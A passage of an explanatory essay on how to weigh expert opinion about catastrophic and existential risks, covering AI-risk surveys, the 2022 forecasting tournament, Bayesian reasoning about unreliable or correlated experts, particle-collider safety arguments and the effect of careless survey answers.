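# How to weigh expert opinion on catastrophic risks when some experts may be unreliable

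## What do experts say about catastrophic risks, and how can their estimates go wrong?

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity, such as a nuclear war, a severe pandemic or an accident with a powerful technology. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires from past fires, but human extinction has no past cases to count. People who want to estimate these risks therefore mostly ask experts, through interviews, surveys and forecasting tournaments.

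Expert estimates of the risk from AI vary enormously. In September 2026, CBS News reported that a senior researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, saw a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2023 gave a median of 5% for extinction or something comparably bad, with no deadline. Superforecasters, generalists with an unusually accurate record on short-run questions, gave medians in 2022 of 0.38% for extinction through AI by 2100 and 0.03% by 2050. The Anthropic researcher's figure is more than three hundred times the superforecasters' figure for 2050, although it covers a shorter period. Individual estimates vary even more. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the danger at 99%, while Yann LeCun,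 a Turing Award winner, considers it practically zero.

Some of this gap comes from comparing different events over different periods. Killing every human is a narrower outcome than permanently disempowering humanity, and an estimate for the next ten years covers less time than one for the next century. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like 10% lends scientific authority to a claim with no data behind it. Deadlines can also change in retelling. The same essay quotes the researcher's "within the next decade" and a few lines later restates it as "by 2030". An estimate means little without the exact event, the deadline and the date it was made. Most of the disagreement remains even when all three are known.

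### Terms

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person expects an event, whether or not there are frequencies to check the number against. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.05 to a coup next year expects it about as much as drawing the only black ball from a bag of twenty.

Odds express the same belief by dividing the probability that the event happens by the probability that it does not. A probability of 5% equals odds of 1 to 19, and 0.38% equals odds of about 1 to 262.

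Analysts summarise a group's answers with the mean (the sum of the answers divided by their number) or the median (the middle answer when they are sorted). Suppose five experts say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90%. The median is 5% and the mean is 21.6%. If the last expert changes their answer from 90% to 10%, the mean drops to 5.6% and the median stays at 5%.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days given a 70% chance of rain. Extinction forecasts are hard to test this way. Suppose one group puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and another puts it at 3%. If humanity survives, the groups will have given that outcome probabilities of 99.62% and 97%, so the result would barely favour one group over the other.

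A domain expert has specialist knowledge of a particular hazard. A virologist, for example, is a domain expert on pandemics but a layperson on nuclear command systems. A superforecaster has no such speciality and qualifies through a record of accurate forecasts, for instance by ranking near the top on hundreds of questions about elections, wars and prices that all resolved within a year or two.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

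In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published peer-reviewed work in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). To their knowledge, it was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. About 15% of the people they contacted took part.

Nearly all participants answered a general question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming such machines will exist at some point, participants divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. The median probability for the extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

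To find out what respondents had in mind, Grace and colleagues also asked each participant one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. All three were about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species.

| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
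| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

For the question about AI advances with no deadline, the mean is more than three times the median. Most answers are low, but a minority of high ones raises the average, so a journalist could truthfully report the same 1,321 answers as "5%" (the median) or "16%" (the mean). The middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points. The question about losing control of AI drew higher numbers, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could end humanity and so cannot be more probable than all of them together. The answers are therefore inconsistent as a group, although no individual contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version of the question.

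About 68% of these respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Grace and colleagues also asked 671 participants how far people's concerns about future AI risks stem from misunderstandings of AI research, and about 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

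The medians barely moved between rounds. In 2022, 149 people answered the question about AI advances with no deadline, and their answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7%. But on the general question, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38% in one year, according to the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025).

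That version covers only the 2022 and 2023 rounds, but the team has also run a 2024 round. When a forum user, AlexChalk (2025), asked for newer data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon". They do not seem to have appeared as of early December 2026, and researchers still compare their results with the old figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for example, put an adapted form of the no-deadline question to the audience of an event at Harvard University and compared the answers with the 2023 survey. The audience's median was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times that of the AI researchers. The paper attributes this gap largely to who chose to attend, along with changes in wording and more than two years of AI progress. The 5% median is best read as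 the opinion of publishing AI researchers in October 2023.

### The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to see what happens when forecasters argue with one another and have money at stake, instead of just answering a survey. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological hazards or existential risk in general.

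Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages of deliberation in which participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written reasons. The organisers gave prizes for good reasons. Nobody could grade forecasts beyond 2030 in time, so for these the organisers also asked each participant to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and gave the highest scores to the closest predictions. This method, called reciprocal scoring, rewarded participants for knowing other people's opinions, whether or not they understood the risk.

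The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of all humans (around 800 million people) within five years, and counted any fall of the world population below 5,000 as extinction. They asked about pathogens in a separate survey after the main tournament because some funders worried about spreading dangerous ideas. The totals for all causes come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the other medians from Hadshar.

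| Hazard | Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% |
| All causes | Domain experts | 20% | 6% |
| All causes | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

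The ranking of hazards depends on how severe a catastrophe is being forecast. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. A claim that "experts rank AI above nuclear war", or the reverse, is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the severity.

The size of the gap between experts and superforecasters also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The Forecasting Research Institute, which uses percentage points, describes the two groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The ratios for these two risks are similar. The nuclear experts' median for extinction through nuclear weapons was 0.55%, according to a reader's comment below the announcement, which is about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%.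 The AI experts' median for extinction through AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio on AI is larger for nearer dates. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts gave 0.02%, two hundred times the superforecasters' 0.0001%.

A survey after the tournament suggests that the two groups disagreed mostly about what powerful AI would do once it existed, rather than how soon it would arrive. Participants were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined here as AI that can fully stand in for human labour or that transforms the economy to a comparable degree, exists by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting values differ from those in the table because fewer people answered.) The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about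 nine times. The institute reports that few participants changed their minds during months of discussion, even among the most active.

These results are also dated. Forecasters made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer estimates from a standing panel that answered questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The definition of catastrophe was close to the tournament's, with AI as the direct cause. The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. These estimates came from a different panel, under assumptions that the tournament did not impose, so they cannot show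 whether experts have become more or less worried since 2022. They do show that an expert's estimate can depend heavily on an assumption that a headline leaves out.

### The spread within each group

Medians also don't show how much the members of a group disagree. In the tournament's published data, the highest superforecaster estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty. When superforecasters and domain experts are combined, the middle 90% of nonzero estimates still range from about one in a million to 37%.

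It is easy to mistake the confidence intervals in published tables for a measure of this spread. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues quote the tournament's medians for AI extinction by 2100 with 95% intervals:

| Group | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological experts | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
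| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

This kind of interval shows how much the median might have changed if the organisers had drawn other people from the same pool. It doesn't measure how much the members disagree, let alone how far the median is from the truth. A group with widely differing opinions can still have a narrow interval if it has enough members and many of their estimates are near the median.

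When answers are this far apart, most must be badly wrong, or at least based on far worse information than the best ones. Grace and colleagues similarly conclude that because respondents to their survey differ so much, only a limited number can be close to the truth. We can't tell which ones from the estimates alone, so it helps to ask how an estimate can go wrong.

### Four sources of unreliability

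Some answers don't reflect a considered view, because a respondent may misread the question, hurry through to collect a payment, or type an absurd number to make a point. Grace and colleagues paid their participants, which helps recruit people with no strong interest in the subject but can also attract people who rush. One question asked how much less AI would have progressed over a decade with half the researchers, funding or other inputs. Far more people answered exactly 0% or exactly 100% than Grace and colleagues had expected, and they suspected that some had misunderstood the question. Tournaments can have similar problems. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single first forecast about pandemics, losing motivation as the months went on, and finding other people's notes hastily written.

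Lack of relevant knowledge is harder to spot, because someone who lacks it may still be careful, honest and eminent. Estimating the chance that AI destroys humanity requires several different judgments. According to Hadshar's summary, the tournament's teams argued over whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, whether its goals would diverge from human ones, whether people would give it control of critical systems, and how it could kill everyone, including the millions who live in very remote places. A machine-learning researcher has professional knowledge of the first two questions and perhaps none of the others. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting, and only about 10% of those respondents reported having thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Superforecasters have forecasting skill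 but lack expertise in AI. Their records come mostly from short-range questions on politics and economics, and Hadshar sees limited evidence that their skill carries over to technical fields, distant dates or unprecedented events.

A third respondent might be attentive and well informed but still biased. Money, reputation and loyalty can bias a judgement in either direction without any intention to deceive. An AI company's staff might have reasons to play the danger down, or to play it up, as some readers suspected when Anthropic employees warned of it in September 2026. Social circles matter too. About 42% of the tournament's experts, against 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about existential risk is common. That does not prove that the movement raised their estimates, since people who already think the risk is high have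 more reason to attend.

Participants in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Knowledge of neural networks cannot explain a person's view of smallpox, so something more general must be influencing the estimates. It could be a gloomy temperament or the mood of one's friends. It could also be a reasoned belief that modern societies cope badly with large shocks, which would justify higher estimates for all three risks. The correlation alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

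In the remaining kind of error, a whole field makes the same mistake. Its members read the same papers, learned from the same teachers and have the same gaps in their experience. For example, no AI researcher has watched a civilisation build a machine more capable than itself. They may also copy one another without noticing. The tournament's organisers gave participants earlier expert estimates, where these existed, as background reading, so a mistake in an old survey could carry over into a new forecast. Superforecasters are also at risk of shared errors because, as Hadshar remarks, they are a relatively small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

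### Why more respondents do not cure a shared error

Individual experts' mistakes tend to cancel out when many estimates are averaged. If one expert guesses too high because of a misreading and another too low because of haste, the average of many such guesses can be close to the truth even when hardly any single guess is. Grace and colleagues appeal to this effect when they defend the use of their survey. The mistakes cancel only if they are largely independent of one another.

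The average reading of a hundred thermometers in one room will be good if each has its own random fault. But if they all left the factory reading two degrees high, the average will also be two degrees high, and adding a thousand more from the same factory will only make the wrong figure look more certain.

The same point in symbols: write each expert's answer as the sum of three parts,

answer = *t* + *b* + *e*

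where *t* is the estimate that a fully informed and careful judge would give, *b* is the error common to the field, and *e* is the expert's own error, different for each person and zero on average. Averaging *n* experts shrinks the personal part and leaves the common part alone. If *b* has a typical size (standard deviation) of *s*, and *e* a typical size of *p*, then the typical error of the average is

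√(*s*² + *p*²/*n*)

As *n* grows, *p*²/*n* goes to zero and the error settles at *s*.

When probabilities range over many powers of ten, it makes sense to measure these errors in powers of ten and average the logarithms of the answers. Suppose, using invented but modest values, that experts' personal errors are typically a factor of ten (*p* = 1) and the field's common error is typically a factor of about three (*s* = 0.5). A single expert is then typically off by a factor of 13, and the average of 25 experts by a factor of 3.5. Adding another 2,475 experts only reduces this to 3.2. Under these assumptions, the average of any number of experts from the same field is no more accurate than the average of five experts whose errors are fully independent.

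The survey answers can't be used to detect the shared error *b*, because the spread among respondents, and so every margin of error calculated from it, depends only on their individual errors *e*. Between 2022 and 2023, the number of people who answered the no-deadline question about AI advances rose from 149 to 1,321, which cut the standard error of the mean from about 1.8 percentage points to about 0.6. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of what AI researchers think on average, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how far they might be mistaken as a group. Agreement wouldn't reduce it either, since a unanimous field would give the same answers whether its members had found the truth or had all learned the same mistake.

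Errors shared by a whole group can be detected only by comparing its forecasts with actual events or with the forecasts of a group trained differently. The tournament allowed the second comparison. The interval around the superforecasters' median for AI extinction ends at 0.75%, and the one around the general existential-risk experts' median begins at 1.9%, so sampling error is a poor explanation for the gap. Ignorance of the other side's arguments is also an unconvincing explanation, because both groups had months to read and answer them. The members of at least one group probably share a large error. Ten times as many participants would have narrowed both intervals without reducing that error.

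## How much should one expert's warning or reassurance change what we believe?

Someone thinks a danger has a 1% chance of being real, and then hears an expert warn about it. How much the 1% should rise depends on how likely the expert was to give the warning if the danger is real, and how likely if it is not. The first probability divided by the second is the warning's likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the listener's new odds equal the old odds multiplied by this ratio. If the expert would have warned either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

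### A single warning

We rarely know whether a particular expert is reliable, so let *r* be the probability that they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reliable expert warns with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it isn't. An unreliable expert warns with probability 0.3 either way. A listener who can't tell which sort of expert is speaking has to average over both (the vertical bar means "given"):

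P(warning | danger) = 0.9*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*)

P(warning | no danger) = 0.05*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.8, these come to 0.78 and 0.10, a ratio of 7.8. Odds of 1 to 99 become 7.8 to 99, or a probability of 7.3%. The table also gives the effect of a reassurance, assuming that an expert who doesn't warn says the danger isn't real.

| Chance that the expert is reliable | Ratio of a warning | 1% becomes | Ratio of a reassurance | 1% becomes |
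|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 15.4% | 0.11 | 0.11% |
| 80% | 7.8 | 7.3% | 0.24 | 0.25% |
| 50% | 3.4 | 3.3% | 0.48 | 0.49% |
| 0% | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1% |

A one-in-five chance that the expert is unreliable more than halves the strength of the warning as evidence. Most of the loss comes from false alarms, whose probability doubles from 5% to 10%, while the probability of a warning when the risk is real only drops from 90% to 78%. Silence is weaker evidence of safety than a reassurance because, as Price (2022) points out in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, scientists who raise such risks may face disapproval as doomsayers.

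How much a warning should change our beliefs also depends on what unreliable experts tend to say. If those in the example were alarmists who warned 90% of the time whatever the facts, the ratio at *r* = 0.8 would fall from 7.8 to 4.1. If they warned only 5% of the time, it would rise to 14.6. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, criticises models in which an imperfect witness answers at random, because what real witnesses say usually depends on the truth, even if only because they want to hide it. In one of McGrew's examples, a woman announces the winner of a 100-ticket lottery, and her brother, who owns ticket 1, has threatened her. If she names ticket 1, the probability that it won rises from 1% to only 8%. If she names ticket 2, against her own interest, the probability that ticket 2 won rises from 1% to 83%.

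Some philosophers think that a sufficiently improbable claim discredits whoever makes it, and they are partly right. In the example with *r* = 0.8, the warning lowers the probability that the expert is reliable from 80% to 44%, because a false alarm was much more likely than a real danger. But it also raises the probability of the danger from 1% to 7.3%. McGrew shows that both effects can occur together, and that a second, independent witness can restore some of the first witness's lost credibility. Here a second warning would raise the probability of the danger to 38% and the probability that the first expert is reliable to 60%.

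All this assumes that the listener chose the expert before knowing what they would say. News outlets often choose experts because of what they say. Suppose a reporter asks twenty such experts and writes a story if any of them warns. The chance of at least one warning is 88% if there is no danger and almost 100% if there is. The headline "Expert warns of catastrophe" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.14 and raises a 1% probability of danger to about 1.1%. Nearly half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the risk at 10% or more, with no deadline. For a reader who already knew that, the main new information in the Anthropic researcher's warning was its ten-year deadline.

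### Ten warnings

We can multiply experts' likelihood ratios if the experts are independent, which means that once we know whether the danger is real, knowing what one expert said doesn't help us predict what another will say. Ten independent warnings with a ratio of 7.8 each have a joint ratio of 7.8¹⁰, or about 830 million. They would raise a 1% probability of danger to near certainty, leaving about a one in eight million chance that the danger isn't real.

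If nine of the ten just repeat the first, they add nothing. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proves this by writing the joint ratio of two experts, X and Y, as a product:

[P(X warns | danger) ÷ P(X warns | no danger)] × [P(Y warns | X warns, danger) ÷ P(Y warns | X warns, no danger)]

If expert Y is as likely to agree with expert X when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's agreement adds no evidence. This is true even if Y repeats only 40% of X's warnings, as long as the rate is the same for true and false ones. Y's agreement counts only if Y had some chance of catching X's mistake, for example by running a separate experiment or checking X's reasoning for errors.

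Most real groups of experts lie between these extremes. Suppose the experts are independent except for a 1% chance that they share an error, such as a flawed textbook result, that makes all of them warn whether or not there is a danger. The table shows how an initial 1% probability of danger changes if every expert asked gives a warning, with *r* = 0.8 throughout.

| Number of warnings | Fully independent | 1% chance of a shared error | Copies of the first |
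|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 6.8% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 38% | 24% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 83% | 31% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 23% | 7.3% |
| 10 | over 99.9999% | 8.5% | 7.3% |
| 20 | over 99.9999% | 1.7% | 7.3% |

If the experts may share an error, the probability of danger peaks at three warnings and then falls. Each expert has a 22% chance of missing a real danger, so twenty warnings in a row would be surprising even if the danger were real, and a shared error becomes the better explanation. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes this effect in archaeological evidence, legal evidence and cryptographic tests. The probability would not fall if the danger were so obvious that no competent expert could miss it. Even then, if there is a 1% chance that every expert would warn even if there were no danger, the joint ratio cannot exceed 100, however many experts warn.

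### Reassurance with a number attached

Experts who reassure the public about a physics experiment or an asteroid often go further than "it's safe" and calculate a tiny probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that we shouldn't adopt such a number as our own. The expert has worked out how probable the catastrophe is if the argument is sound, and the argument might not be. With X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the probability we need is

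P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and we think the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million. This makes the total risk about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the calculation to one in a trillion would barely change the total. Declaring the catastrophe impossible wouldn't help either, because that only removes the risk that applies if the argument is sound.

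This correction matters only when the estimated risk is very small. The same doubts about a report's argument would hardly change an estimate of 10%.

The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. None of these rates comes from physics, and many of the errors were too small to overturn a conclusion, but a field would have to be extraordinary to have an error rate a million times lower.

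To judge a particular argument, Ord and colleagues split it into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. The argument is sound only if all three hold up:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

Theories, models and calculations have all failed in the past. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the theory of his time left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

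Physicists also disagree about how secure their theories are. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) reports a bet with Renato Renner on whether physics will have moved beyond standard quantum measurement theory by 2040. Kent has staked one case of wine against Renner's hundred, which are fair odds if the chance is about 1%. Most such discoveries would leave any given safety argument intact, but a 1% chance is ten million times as large as a one-in-a-billion chance.

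### The collider case

The best-known test of this reasoning involved particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that converts everything it touches into the same kind of matter. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One group, Dar and colleagues, calculated that the chance of a disaster over ten years of operation was below 2 in 100 million.

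These papers combined careful physics with careless statements about risk. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found that the other group, Busza and colleagues, had described this limit as 100 million times lower than safety required, although a limit 100 million times higher would have allowed the near-certain destruction of the Earth. They had also called a limit of about 1 in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism they withdrew these judgements and said that they relied on their theoretical arguments anyway. Kent adds that such figures are only upper limits, and that treating them as estimates of the risk is also a mistake, because it can exaggerate the danger.

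After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another flaw. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because if it had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice. Correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion still held, but the experts had missed a flaw in the original argument for it.

Fears about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, centred on black holes. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how the reassurances changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that this one might, if space has extra dimensions. CERN answered in a 2003 report that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation,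 a process that no experiment had confirmed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned Hawking radiation, and CERN commissioned new work.

The result was a long paper by Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, with several layers of defence:

- Quantum theory implies that such a black hole would decay almost instantly, since no conservation law protects it.
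- If it didn't decay, it would probably carry an electric charge. The Earth would stop charged black holes made by cosmic rays, so its survival shows that they are harmless. To be dangerous, a black hole would have to lose its charge without evaporating, and the two processes depend on similar quantum principles.
- If it were stable and neutral all the same, its growth would depend on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary form. Below about 20 nanometres, it would grow too slowly to matter within the lifetime of the solar system. Above about 1.5 nanometres, similar black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs, dense dead stars that astronomers know to be over a billion years old. Every possible distance falls under at least one of these two arguments.

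Giddings and Mangano conclude that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever". When the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected that the danger had not been ruled out, they replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). Johnson notes that they addressed only some of Plaga's arguments.

Ord and colleagues accept that the layers make the case much stronger, but they ask how strong it needs to be. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the world population at the time. If society were willing to accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives for the collider, the total risk would have to stay below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments of this apparent quality contains a serious error, the chance of disaster given such an error in this argument would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues stress that the numbers are only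 illustrations, but they see no good reason to be confident that the chance is that low, and they conclude that the safety report should not have settled the question.

### Objections to the flawed-argument formula

An obvious reply is that a mistake could just as well have made the calculated risk too high. That is true for middling probabilities. When the calculated risk is one in a billion, though, almost any other value is higher, so doubt pushes the estimate up. (For the same reason, doubt about an argument that makes disaster nearly certain pushes the estimate down.)

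Any argument that an experiment is safe could be wrong, but further arguments reduce the chance that all of them fail. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. As with witnesses, this works only to the extent that the arguments are independent. If all three rest on an assumption that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 in 1,000. In Giddings and Mangano's paper, a failure of quantum theory could undermine the first two layers together. The white dwarf argument is more independent, because it doesn't assume that black holes decay and relies on observed stars.

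It helps to have independent people as well as independent arguments. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* recommends one team to make the case for safety and another to look for weaknesses in it. CERN had less separation than this, since all five members of the group that assessed the collider's safety came from its own theory division, according to Johnson. One of CERN's theorists, John Ellis, told *Physics World* in 2010 that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion", because the cosmic-ray argument always settled the matter. Taken only as testimony, a reassurance that experts would have given whether or not the collider was safe has a likelihood ratio of 1. The published argument is stronger evidence because outsiders can check its steps, regardless of who wrote it.

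The weakest point of the formula is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Johnson points out that a faulty safety assessment wouldn't make the collider dangerous. Nobody has a record of failed arguments about the end of the world from which to calculate this probability, and *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons*, a blog post written during the dispute in 2008, raised the question of what kind of estimate would be right. The expected loss therefore depends almost entirely on a guess. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed and P(X | not A) is 1%, the expected loss is 6,500 lives. If P(X | not A) is one in a billion, the expected loss is less than a thousandth of one life. Ord and colleagues have shown that nobody should believe a catastrophe risk of 10⁻⁴⁰ because a calculation produced it, but not that the collider was too dangerous to run.

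The philosopher Robert Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, rejects appeals to unknown dangers altogether. Crease trusts probabilities based on observed frequencies and sound principles, like those of coin tosses and human mortality, and thinks it foolish to act on subjective ones. This is a fair objection to people who say "you never know" without naming a mechanism. Ord and colleagues would agree that dropping a pencil needs no safety review, since not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. But physicists had described a mechanism for black holes at the collider in their own journals. Crease's rule would also leave us with nothing to say about any unprecedented danger, since such dangers have no observed frequency.

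Ord and colleagues admit that their argument could be flawed. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is, and that the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, a 10% chance that the risk is one in a million brings the average to about one in ten million. That is still a hundred times the report's estimate.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

A physicist could check Giddings and Mangano's equations, but most people who have to form a view about a catastrophic risk can't check such work, and they may face two experts who contradict each other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts' competence (including their degrees and posts), signs of interests or bias, and past track records.

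Laypeople often can't judge experts' arguments directly because many of the premises are "esoteric" in Goldman's terms, meaning that only specialists can tell whether they are true. A layperson can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several standing, and infer that the first probably knows more. But this is evidence about the experts rather than the subject, and a polished debater can exploit it. Johnson similarly suggests that judges ruling on an experiment they don't understand can look at how long and complicated the safety argument is, because each extra step gives the people who made it another chance to let their wishes influence their choice of data or assumptions.

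Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of an expert's reliability. A layperson can't check today whether a solar eclipse will happen in 2130, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether it does. An expert who forecasts human extinction has to be judged on their forecasts about other questions.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that laypeople can reliably use these clues to reach better-justified views. Guerrero, another philosopher, points out that we often don't know which experts are biased, or suspect that all of them may be. In the model above, that ignorance lowers *r* for every expert, which weakens each statement but doesn't make it worthless as long as *r* stays above zero.

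Philosophers also disagree about whether the number of experts on each side matters. A worked example in *A defense of Columbo* (2010) confirms that when independent witnesses start out equally reliable, the majority deserves more trust. In Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner's model, each person whose opinion deserves some respect moves the listener a little further toward that opinion. Goldman objects that a guru with a thousand obedient followers would then count a thousand times over. John Pollock replied that without evidence to the contrary, we may treat experts' opinions as independent and count them. Goldman considers this a bad default, because people who work in the same field have usually learned from the same few colleagues, even if they have never influenced one another directly. But we should probably presume that scientists who regularly attack each other's work are partly independent.

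Goldman has the stronger argument, and accepting it can greatly change the estimate. Suppose ten experts say a danger is not real and three warn of it, all with *r* = 0.8. If the ten are repeating a single source while the three worked separately, an initial probability of 1% should rise to 54%. Counting all thirteen as independent would instead lower it to about 1 in 270,000.

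## What does a small share of careless or insincere answers do to a survey?

A few careless or insincere answers barely change a survey's result when most people put a probability at around 30%, but they can produce almost the entire result when most people put it near zero.

The contamination share, written ε (the Greek letter epsilon), is the fraction of answers that come from unreliable respondents, whose answers carry little information about the risk. If the sound answers have a mean of *m* and the unreliable ones a mean of *q*, then

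observed mean = (1 − ε)*m* + ε*q*

Suppose 99% of respondents say 0.01% and the other 1% say 50%. The mean is 0.51%, about fifty times what nearly everyone believes. If the sound respondents had said 30%, the same bad answers would have raised the mean only to 30.2%.

The effect on the mean depends on how large ε*q* is compared with *m*. If sound answers are 0.01% and unreliable ones are 50%, one unreliable respondent in 5,000 doubles the mean. A single answer moves the mean more in a small group. If one of the roughly 85 superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had typed 99% as a joke for extinction through AI by 2100, that answer would have added about 1.2 percentage points to the group's mean, three times the group's median of 0.38%.

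### Why rare events are the worst case

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people about an experience that only 10 of them have had. If 2% of each group answer wrongly, about 20 of the 990 who haven't had it will say yes, while probably none of the 10 who have will say no. The survey will then show about 30 cases, three times the true number.

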